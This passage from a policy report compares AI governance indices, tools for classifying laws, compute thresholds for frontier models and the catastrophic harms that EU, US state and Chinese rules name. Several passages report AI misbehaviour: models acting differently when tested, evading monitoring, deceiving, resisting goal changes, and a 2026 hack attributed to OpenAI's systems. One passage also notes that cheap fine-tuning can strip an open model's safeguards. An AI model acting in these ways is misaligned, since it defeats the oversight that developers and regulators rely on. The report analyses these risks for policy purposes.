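B: 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 4 + 3 + 5) = 2.8.

If the other four categories share the remaining weight equally, A wins when safety counts for more than 20% and B wins when it counts for less. Prabhakar and colleagues let researchers set their own weights only if they announce and justify them before scoring and also report the result with equal weights. This prevents anyone from adjusting the weights until their preferred country wins. They also advise readers to start with the category scores, which would show that B is weak on safety.

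Averaging also treats the steps between scores as equal, which no choice of weights can fix. The scores are ordered descriptions, and Prabhakar and colleagues say the steps between them are not necessarily equal. Moving from silence to a vague statement about misuse raises the average as much as moving from a clear rule to a very detailed one, although the second change might do far more to stop someone making a weapon.

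### A test on legal force

Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate the method with one item, legal status and force. If each portfolio contains only the main AI-specific documents, the EU and South Korea score 5 because both have binding AI statutes. Singapore scores 2 because its Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary. Singapore's lower score doesn't mean its advice is worse, and it would need rechecking if the scorers added the country's binding sector-specific rules to its portfolio.

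Other countries are harder to place on this scale. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, which suggests a 5, but a 5 also requires strong penalties, and the Act has none for private companies. An executive order that creates clear legal duties can score a 4, because the scale measures how binding a rule is on the cut-off date, not how long it is likely to last.

Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any complete portfolio, so nobody knows how often trained scorers would agree. They warn against drawing conclusions from small differences in scores until someone has measured this. For now, the framework is most useful as a demanding checklist. It requires researchers to state which documents they read and which provision supports each judgement. Many of the qualitative studies leave one or the other unclear.

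### What the international indices measure

International indices already cover far more countries, but they measure more than the content of laws. Prabhakar and colleagues compare three of them:

| Index | What it measures | Coverage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition (2026) | Progress towards AI that respects human rights | 135 countries, 38 indicators | Policies, signs of implementation, civil-society activity |
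| AGILE Index (2025) | National capacity to govern AI | 40 countries, 43 indicators | Policy documents, governance practice, research output, exposure to risk |
| Government AI Readiness Index (2025) | Governments' ability to use AI for public benefit | 195 governments, 69 indicators | State capacity, infrastructure, skills, the technology sector |

For the Global Index on Responsible AI, a South African think tank hired one local expert in each country to collect evidence. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* puts the average score at roughly 35 out of 100. The second edition distinguishes more sharply than the first between having a policy and carrying it out, and the experts found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy was active. Checking implementation is an advantage over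 grading texts alone. But the evidence stops at 30 September 2025, so the index can't reflect how South Korea's AI Basic Act or California's frontier law has worked since taking effect in January 2026.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, work mainly at research institutes in Beijing. Zeng's group had also used the AGILE approach for a narrower ranking, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which covers the same number of countries. Its order is almost the reverse of the responsible AI ranking for the countries below:

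| Country | Responsible AI score | AI safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74.66 | 22.8 |
| Italy | 72.71 | 27.7 |
| Ireland | 71.39 | 22.4 |
| France | 70.32 | 54.5 |
| Japan | 55.66 | 66.6 |
| United States | 53.34 | 76.0 |
| South Korea | 47.69 | 70.3 |
| China | 43.58 | 72.7 |

The two scales are not interchangeable, so Norway's 74.66 and China's 72.7 can't be compared directly. The reversal is largely due to the teams' decisions to count different things. Countries score higher on the safety index for having a national AI safety institute, producing safety research and patents, and participating in ten international initiatives. Norway had no such institute and was involved in only one of the initiatives, while the US was involved in all ten. These criteria don't measure whether Norwegians have better legal protection from harmful AI than Americans do.

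Some entries in the safety index are also doubtful. Argentina ranks 13th, ahead of Italy, although it took part in none of the ten initiatives. The index counts Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as an AI safety institution, citing a government page about fighting cybercrime. But this is a police unit that uses AI to catch criminals, not an institute that tests whether AI models are dangerous.

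The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how well governments can use AI. Egypt shares the top score of 100 for policy capacity with the UK, Serbia and Australia but ranks 51st overall, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. A country can therefore do very well on policy and still have a middling total because it lacks computers or skilled staff. Egypt rose 14 places in a year, but Oxford Insights introduced a new methodology in 2025, which may partly explain the rise.

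Who publishes an index may also matter. In July 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a Chinese centre, ranked China second to the US in another governance index (*Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026). In the responsible AI index, published the same month, China came fifth in Asia alone. The difference in rank could reflect national sympathies or, equally, an honest disagreement over whether good governance means developing AI and sharing its benefits or protecting people's rights.

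None of these indices measures dual-use risk separately. The *Global Index for AI Safety* comes closest, and its introduction mentions AI's "dual-use nature". But its cybersecurity score covers a country's cybersecurity in general, and most of the laws it counts are about cybersecurity and information security. The responsible AI index looks at misuse, and its experts found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. But that is mainly a human-rights issue, and a country could do well on it without any rule about models that help people make pathogens. Researchers have developed grading schemes closer to dual-use risk, such as one with 65 criteria for managing catastrophic risk, but these grade companies' safety frameworks rather than governments' laws.

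### Policy databases

Computers can help read AI policies once someone has collected the texts. AGORA, a database run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, stores AI laws and policies with tags that describe their content. OECD.AI, the OECD's policy observatory, catalogues and summarises national policies. In *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026) find OECD.AI valuable as a catalogue but note that users can't query the documents directly or ask how several countries handle the same issue.

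Counts of documents in the AGORA database are a poor measure of what governments around the world require, because the database reflects the interests of the people who built it. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) reports that more than half of AGORA's documents come from the US Congress. A researcher who counted topics in AGORA would mostly be measuring what American legislators write about, and many of the bills Congress produces never become law.

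### Classifying laws by computer

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that estimates how much a policy has to do with five topics: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They wrote 31 short definitions of more specific subjects, such as export controls or incident reporting, and gathered 91 policies as models. A language model then turned each definition, and each 200-word passage of the policies, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The tool measures this with the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

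$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

For each definition, the tool keeps the score of the passage that matches best. A short but important clause therefore still counts in a long bill, but one stray passage can also raise the score of the whole document. The tool then combines the results into a score out of 100 for each topic.

About 80% of the policies (73 of 91) scored highest for the topic under which the team had filed them. The team had used the same policies to develop the definitions, so this is not an independent measure of accuracy. Most of the mismatches were among the 20 safety policies. On average, these scored higher for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3), partly because both sets of definitions include cybersecurity. The tool is thus least reliable at telling apart the two topics most relevant to dual-use AI. None of the 13 definitions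 under those topics mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Carvão and colleagues also tried the tool on 883 American public-sector documents from AGORA. It produced roughly the same totals as two commercial language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but the models differed on how to divide documents between safety and national security. Similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, since two classifiers can each label 100 documents as antitrust without labeling the same ones. The team checked some of the results by hand against AGORA's tags but did not publish an error rate.

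Carvão and colleagues argue that commercial models' scores often reflect only the main subject of a law. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, while their tool gave it 50.31 and 39.24. But their tool may overstate secondary subjects. It gave the AI provisions of an American defence act 49.29 for antitrust, almost the same as the Digital Markets Act, one of the EU's main competition laws for technology companies. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that models like theirs tend to squeeze scores into a narrow range, so part of the overlap they find between topics may come from the method.

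A more basic limitation is that the tool detects which subjects a law covers but not what the law does about them. A clause that bans the export of a model and one that exempts it from export controls could receive similar scores. Researchers studying dual-use AI usually want to find that difference. One national-security expert who answered the team's survey urged them to drop that topic because of "unacceptable error rates in high-stakes domains".

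### Asking questions across many laws

Retrieval systems instead answer questions by searching a collection for relevant passages and giving them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Ford and colleagues built one with 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions. They split statutes by article or section so that the system could cite the right provision, and for questions about a single country they ranked enacted laws above bills and strategies.

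They tested it with 50 questions and had GPT-4 mark the answers on two scales from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, and relevancy is how well the answer addresses the question. One comparison question failed at the retrieval stage, leaving 49:

| Type of question | Number marked | Faithfulness | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jurisdiction or provision | 25 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
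| Comparison between jurisdictions | 24 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| All questions | 49 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The system was weakest at comparing countries, which is what a researcher studying several of them needs most. When asked how the Egyptian and Indian AI strategies compare, it found plenty about Egypt but almost nothing about India. Its answer scored 0.86 for faithfulness because it acknowledged this gap, but 0 for relevancy because it did not make the comparison. Such gaps are likely to be common, since 45 of the 68 jurisdictions have only one document in the collection. North America has 95 documents from four jurisdictions, while Africa has 13 from eleven.

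Neither scale measures whether an answer is legally correct. The system correctly explained an article of the EU's data-protection law but scored only 0.5 for faithfulness, probably because the search had returned fragments of the text. It is more dangerous when a misleading answer scores well, which can happen if the answer closely follows outdated sources. When asked to compare the UK and Canada, the system described Canada's approach through its proposed AI and Data Act and scored 0.97 for relevancy, although the bill had stalled by 2025.

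Better search may not lead to better answers either. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* reports this finding for an AGORA system in which researchers trained both the search component and the model that writes the answers. These systems are useful for finding provisions, but a researcher still has to read each provision and check that it is in force.

### Counting American state bills

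Statistics work best where many legislatures deal with the same subject under similar conditions, as the American states do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills. Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as an AI bill. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes how researchers checked a National Conference of State Legislatures database of about 1,500 bills and found that nearly 400 had nothing to do with AI. Counting every bill in the database would have overstated the number of AI bills by about a third.

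The study covered 1,116 bills introduced between 2020 and 2025, of which 175, or about 16%, became law. The median time to enactment was ten months. States were more likely to pass AI laws if their neighbours had done so. States may be copying one another, but neighbouring states also tend to have similar politics and economies, and the preliminary results don't show which explains the pattern.

Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI laws, 43 between them. California was not in the top ten, though it was the first state to regulate frontier models. Counting laws gives one on frontier models the same weight as one that sets up a committee, so it is a poor measure of which states do most to control dangerous uses of AI.

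Comparing the wording of bills can reveal more about who influenced whom. Carvão and colleagues describe a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University that traced how language spread among 1,804 state and federal bills. The study covers bills only up to April 2025, before California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws, but the same technique could be used to measure how much of the Illinois law's wording comes from the California and New York laws.

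## Which AI models and companies does each law cover?

Laws on the most powerful AI models mostly use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California, New York and South Korea use 10²⁶. In China, coverage depends on whether a company offers a service to the public, and Japan, the UK, Singapore and India have no threshold for models at all. The gap between the European and American thresholds became more important in 2026 because some of the most capable models now fall below the American threshold.

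### The thresholds in each law

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10²³ operations, is roughly where models start to count as general-purpose. It is only indicative, and it comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, although CSIS presents it as part of the AI Act. To count, a model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used ten times the threshold amount of compute. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy, among other basic duties.

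The higher threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission, through its AI Office, can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable, based on criteria such as the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

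California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the National Law Review, the law's heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. A big company therefore can't avoid these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. Frontier developers with less revenue still have some duties, such as publishing a report when they release a new frontier model, although CSIS describes revenue as a condition for being covered at all.

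New York's final text uses the same two figures, according to CSIS. An earlier version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and cheaper "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. CSIS thinks legislators added distilled models because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap but powerful Chinese model released in January 2025. They later removed the distillation rule, which would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

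The examples below assume that Illinois, which followed the other two states closely, uses the same figures. A company would need to check those figures against the Illinois statute.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has special safety duties for the most powerful systems, starting at 10²⁶ operations. Other parts of the Act, such as those on high-impact uses, apply to much smaller systems.

In the US, President Biden's 2023 federal order required reporting to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because models that specialise in biology are much smaller than chatbots but may still help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order, ending both thresholds, and none of the current laws compared here has a separate threshold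 for biology. Trump's order of June 2026 has no compute threshold and covers models based on their cyber abilities.

China's Interim Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there. Under these rules, a modest chatbot can need official approval while a much more powerful model inside a laboratory does not. This scope makes more sense for controlling what the public might read than for limiting dual-use risks, since employees can misuse an unreleased model and hackers can steal it.

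Japan, the UK, Singapore and India impose no special duties on a model for reaching a certain size, though other laws and industry rules still apply.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model, a common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token:

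- To predict the next token, the computer performs about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition.
- To learn from the error, it performs about four more. Half of these work out how to adjust the parameter, and the other half pass the error back to earlier layers of the model.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

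One with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need about

6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The same formula gives a rough figure for many biology models, whose tokens may be letters of DNA instead of pieces of words. A small one with 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens would need about

6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion gives the right estimate, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model far above the EU's higher threshold.

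DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, which provides a check on this estimate. At their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips would have performed about 10²⁵ operations in that time. The two estimates agree if the chips ran at about a third of peak speed, which is realistic for a large training run.

The formula also leaves out later training, which the laws count. The first of the three imaginary models is only 10% below the EU's higher threshold, so training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over.

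### Three models under each law

The table applies each law to these models, assuming that their developers do business in the jurisdiction.

| Law or policy | General model, 9 × 10²⁴ | General model, 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Biology model, 1.2 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties; the Commission could designate it | Presumed systemic risk | Outside the rules for general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Covered; heaviest duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Not covered |
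| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not covered | Covered if revenue exceeds $500 million | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Not covered, if the test matches California's | Covered, if the test matches California's and revenue exceeds $500 million | Not covered, if the test matches California's |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Below the threshold for special safety duties | Above that threshold | Below that threshold |
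| China's Interim Measures | Covered if offered to the public | Covered if offered to the public | Covered if offered to the public |
| Japan, UK, Singapore, India | No model threshold | No model threshold | No model threshold |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Below the reporting threshold | Above the reporting threshold | Above the biological reporting threshold |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Depends on cyber abilities | Depends on cyber abilities | Depends on cyber abilities |

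The biology model is subject to the fewest rules, although it could be the most dangerous of the three if misused. Training it took more than 10²³ operations, but it is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model in the EU because it serves a narrow purpose, producing biological sequences. The Commission couldn't designate it either, because that power covers only general-purpose models. The revoked American order is the only entry in the table with a threshold designed for such a model. The model falls outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the order's interim reporting test covered any model above the biological threshold.

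Laws on laboratories, pathogens and exports may still restrict what people do with the biology model, but would not generally require its developer to test it for dangerous abilities before publishing it.

### Why legislators use compute

California's criteria for revising its definitions help explain why compute is an attractive test for coverage. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

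Compute does well on the first two. A company plans a large training run months in advance because it has to reserve the chips, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use, but not how good the finished model will be at finding software flaws. A compute threshold therefore lets California cover developers early. Someone who has only started training is a frontier developer if they intend to use enough compute, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

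Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, at least among models from the same period, and they cost more to train. Few universities or small companies can pay for 10²⁶ operations, so a high threshold spares them from rules that legislators wrote for a few rich developers. Sexton (2026) calls compute a workable proxy in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, but he would prefer definitions based on what models can do.

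Verification is harder because outsiders usually have to rely on estimates, and even counts citing the same research organisation can differ. CSIS cites Epoch AI for three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which makes about 18 above the EU's threshold. Sexton, also citing Epoch AI, gives at least 30 by June 2025. The number can't have fallen, since a model's training compute doesn't shrink, so the two counts probably include different models or accept different levels of uncertainty.

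### What compute thresholds miss

A fixed threshold can become too low or too high. It becomes too low as chips get cheaper and more companies can cross it. Sexton cites a projection of 357 models above 10²⁵ operations by 2030, and 239 above 10²⁶. Many of these models will be much less capable than the best ones that year, so regulators could spend much of their time on models that are no longer unusual.

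A compute threshold becomes too high as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. After three years, a developer could build it without reaching even the EU's higher threshold. The model would be as dangerous as before, and more people could afford to make one.

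A model's ability also depends on how it is trained. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, which comes later, it practises tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 only 137. GPT-4.5 is one of the three models that CSIS lists above 10²⁶ operations. If those estimates are right, the American threshold covers GPT-4.5 but not o3, even though o3 scored higher on the index. The index results come from tests with different settings, so the exact gap is uncertain.

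Governor Newsom raised a similar objection in his veto of SB 1047. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. SB 53 still uses a high compute threshold, but its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

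### Anthropic's statement and American coverage

The future California's legislators had in mind may have arrived within about a year. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a LessWrong forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

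Under California's definition, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because a company becomes a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the law's general duties still apply to Anthropic, such as publishing a plan for managing severe risks. But when it releases a Claude model below the threshold, it would not have to publish the report that California requires for each new frontier model. It could still choose to publish one, as leading developers generally have.

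The more serious gap is that a company could have billions of dollars in revenue and one of the world's best models without ever crossing the threshold, so it would be neither a frontier developer in California nor a covered company in New York. Nesov supposes that an earlier version of Fable needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. A competitor could then match it with about 10²⁶ operations, right at the American threshold. These figures are an outsider's guesses. Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for some of Anthropic's smaller models and lowered the estimate after Kaplan's article, which suggests that people outside a company can't reliably verify its compute.

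The EU is less exposed to this problem for now. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is below the American threshold but at five times the European one, and the Commission can also designate individual models that fall below its threshold. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

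Lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more of today's best models, but also many older ones, and developers might be training models below it in a few years. California is considering a different approach. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes November recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and use. The recommendations are not yet law. They would make the compute threshold less important, but the state would have to decide how much to require of a small company whose model poses little risk.

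### Testing what models can do

Legislators could instead cover any model found in testing to have certain dangerous abilities, such as helping untrained people plan how to produce a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computers. This rule could cover the small biology model and an efficient chatbot while leaving out a huge model that is no use to attackers.

Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their cyber abilities. The EU uses compute, but the Commission can also consider a model's abilities when designating it. Sexton wants the US federal government to have a similar power, with technical advice from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

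The main difficulty is timing, because officials can test a finished model only after it has been trained, when it may already have been stolen or used dangerously inside the company. Test results also depend on the testers' skill. A team that gives a model better tools or more attempts may find abilities that another team missed. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. If the threshold is classified, as under the June 2026 order, a company can't determine for itself whether its model is covered. Letting companies do so is one of California's aims for its definitions.

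Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and ability. It records how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Loss reflects improvements in method, which a count of operations doesn't, but it doesn't change with reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could encourage companies to put more effort into that kind of training. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its ability index, according to Radar Digital. Anthropic therefore proposes looking at several things together, including what the final model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. This approach suits a voluntary agreement among a few developers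 better than a law, because courts and small companies need a rule that is easier to apply.

### Covering companies instead of models

Another option is to regulate companies that do a lot of advanced AI work, whatever the size of each model. The main advantage is that a company can't avoid the rules by training a more efficient model or splitting its work among several models. The rules can also cover internal use and the security of the whole laboratory. They may also suit AI agents, which combine a model with software for controlling a computer. Sexton notes that rules on models alone don't cover such systems.

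SB 53 is partly a company-based law, because its revenue test decides who has the heaviest duties, but that test applies only to companies that cross the compute threshold. Michigan's pending HB 4668 would instead cover developers that spent more than $100 million on compute for their models in the past year, and only those of their models that cost more than $5 million. CSIS suggests that the aim was to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which may seem cheap if one counts only the final training run and not the many experiments that led to it.

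A proposed Californian ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has the broadest set of company tests. The text on the California Attorney General's website lists:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
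- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services;
- training with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- more than 500 employees in AI research, development, safety or deployment.

The initiative has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do. Without such a requirement, company tests could cover a large software company that makes only harmless tools.

The choice of company test matters because a young AI company's revenue, capital and research spending can differ widely. A new laboratory may raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and because the law uses the previous year's revenue, it could stay in the less regulated category for a while after its sales grew rapidly. Tests based on capital or research spending would cover it sooner, but they are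 harder for outsiders to check when the company is private. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the choices California still faces in putting SB 53 into practice.

A law can cover a company without covering every harm or incident involving its systems. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's systems, even though OpenAI had trained one of the three models that CSIS lists as trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

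### Open weights and fine-tuning

The EU gives open-weight models a partial exemption. If a developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, Article 53 of the AI Act doesn't require it to write technical documentation or share it with companies that build on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so it could cover the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model but not the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP one. This seems a reasonable compromise, since developers can't take back published weights and that matters most for the most capable models.

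California's definitions depend on how much compute went into training a model, whether or not its weights are public. China's Interim Measures mainly concern whoever provides a service to the public. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model is therefore responsible for the chatbot, even if another company trained the model.

The rules differ on when someone who fine-tunes a model counts as its developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the imaginary general models, the cutoffs would be 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Most fine-tuning uses far less. In California, a person must have used, or intend to use, enough compute themselves to meet the threshold, so a small company does not become a frontier developer just by adapting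 someone else's frontier model. SB 1047 would have gone further by creating a separate tier for fine-tuned models that had cost at least $10 million.

These rules protect small companies from duties they couldn't realistically meet, but they also don't cover most people who might make an open model more dangerous. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.007% of its original training compute, and may be enough to remove many of its safeguards. No compute threshold could cover this without also covering thousands of harmless projects, so governments have to rely on the original developer's precautions and on laws against misuse.

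### Foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU, but open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from where its model may be used, and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but it could leave a small European company responsible for a model whose training it knows little about.

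South Korea's Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects people or markets in the country, and it requires large foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. China's Interim Measures cover foreign services offered to the public in mainland China, and officials can have them blocked if they break the rules.

California's definition of a frontier developer refers to a "person" and has no exception for foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations meets it just as one in San Francisco would. But California, like any other American state, would find it hard to act against a company with no staff, customers or assets there, such as a foreign developer that only publishes its weights online, even if thousands of Californians download them.

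## Which harmful uses does each law name?

American state laws, the EU's Code of Practice and China's main guidance on AI safety all name weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the loss of human control as dangers of advanced AI. The Code and the Chinese guidance also include large-scale manipulation, which the state laws omit. The instruments differ more in how much harm has to occur before an event counts as an incident. If a model helped an amateur work towards a biological weapon and the police caught him in time, the event would probably not be an incident under either California's law or the EU's Code.

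*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists 314 types of risk found in government rules from the EU, the US and China and in AI companies' own policies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), which followed a month later, uses the same list to test AI models. It gives the sources as eight government frameworks and 16 policies from nine companies, and sorts the risks into four broad groups: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. Both papers are older than the EU's Code and the three state laws on frontier models, which are much narrower because they concentrate on a few extreme dangers.

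### Four dangers side by side

The table compares how five instruments describe the four dangers.

| Instrument | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Large-scale manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | An attack by a model without meaningful human oversight | A model evades its developer or user | Not listed |
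| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Making attacks or accidents easier or more harmful | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (voluntary) | Spreading knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Using AI to carry out attacks | Future AI escapes human control | Using AI to spread false content and sway public opinion |
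| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary for developers) | Not listed | Cyber abilities decide which models it covers | Not listed | Not listed |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Making weapons much easier for non-experts to develop | Powerful offensive operations | Evading human control by deception | Not among its three examples |

California and New York use the same wording, as does the version of the Illinois bill that the state's Senate passed. The California Legislature, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly have published the texts.

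The state laws treat weapons and cyberattacks differently. They cover a model that gives a person expert-level help with a biological weapon, but the cyberattack part of the definition applies only if the model itself acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a criminal with little technical skill uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, choosing the target and approving each step. The attack would fall outside that part of the definition, even if more than 50 patients died. The Code, by contrast, requires developers to consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers, so they should look for the danger that it could help such a criminal.

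This gap matters because in many attacks a person directs the model. CSIS describes the state bills as covering cyberattacks and serious crimes with "limited" human control, but the enacted wording is narrower.

The same part of the state definition covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. A model that ran a huge investment fraud by itself could therefore fall under the definition, but one that flooded an election campaign with propaganda would not, unless it also did something else on the list.

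Loss of control is a more recent addition to the state bills. SB 53 was the first to include it, according to CSIS, and Massachusetts's bill, the Illinois law and New York's final text followed. The states define it in a short phrase about evading the control of a developer or user. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more detailed and covers self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

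Of the Code's definitions, only the one for harmful manipulation has no American counterpart. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. An ordinary advertisement that uses AI is unlikely to qualify, because the risk has to involve large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the Code must always assess these four risks and must also look for others. The Code's examples of other risks include major accidents, threats to privacy and the environment, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. It also lists features that can make a risk worse, such as how easily someone could strip out a model's safeguards or steal its weights. This open-ended search makes the EU's list more adaptable than the state laws, but less predictable for companies, because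 two of them could examine similar models and list different risks.

China's framework is guidance from a national standards committee, which published version 2.0 in September 2025. It names loss of control and weapons, including biological weapons, but it doesn't create legal duties. The binding Interim Measures for generative AI services focus more on what a service may tell the public. They ban content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, for example, but don't name biological weapons.

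### How much harm counts

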